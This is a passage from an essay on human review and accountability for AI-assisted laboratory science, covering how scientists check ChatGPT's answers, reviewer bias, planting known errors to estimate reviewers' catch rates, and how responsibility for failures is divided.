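*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* warns that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe advice. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of what researchers do. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) comes closer to one, using more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests,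 and more often when the task needed more expertise.

The other two thirds are not evidence of blind trust, since scientists can check an answer without telling ChatGPT, and many requests need no check. The pattern suggests that these scientists sensibly put more effort into harder questions. But they had chosen to ask each question, while a reviewer with 200 unfamiliar findings in a queue has less context and more reason to hurry.

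A reviewer who sees the software's answer first, as the human expert did in the test of the X-ray program Dara, may look only for reasons to agree with it. A laboratory could ask reviewers to write down their own reading of the raw data before it shows them the software's. This takes longer, so it suits random audits better than routine approvals.

Laboratories can also test their reviewers by planting known errors. Suppose a laboratory plants ten errors and the reviewers catch six, along with 12 real errors. A catch rate of 60% suggests that there were about 20 real errors and that the reviewers missed about eight. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, and they must be about as hard to spot as the real ones. The laboratory also has to remove all the planted errors afterwards so that they don't contaminate its data.

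### Who answers for a wrong result

An AI agent can't pay damages, lose a job or be struck off a professional register. Guo and colleagues expect people to remain central to accountability even as AI takes over more of the exploration and execution. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* calls for laboratories to log who has authority over goals, scope and ambiguous outcomes.

Responsibility for a failure is hard to assign because many people contribute to one result. Suppose a furnace overheats and ruins a batch of samples. The researcher may have approved too high a limit, a technician may have skipped a calibration, a programmer may have made a mistake in the control code, or the company that supplies the model may have changed it. Unless the laboratory has assigned these responsibilities beforehand and recorded which versions of the code and model were in use, each of them can plausibly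 blame someone else.

A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each person can control. Researchers would answer for the limits they set on a campaign, the laboratory's managers for maintenance and staffing, and developers for faults in their software. Authors would answer for the claims they publish, including any that an agent drafted. Contracts and national laws may divide legal liability differently.

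Human review fails if a laboratory makes one person responsible for every finding without giving them enough time to check. A reviewer who must approve 200 findings in 60 hours can sign them all but cannot examine each one properly. If a serious error gets through, the managers who set the workload should share responsibility with the reviewer who signed.

The people who sign a scientific paper are already responsible for correcting it, even when machines did much of the work. The A-Lab's robots made the samples for a 2023 paper and its software first identified them, but the people who signed the paper had to correct it.
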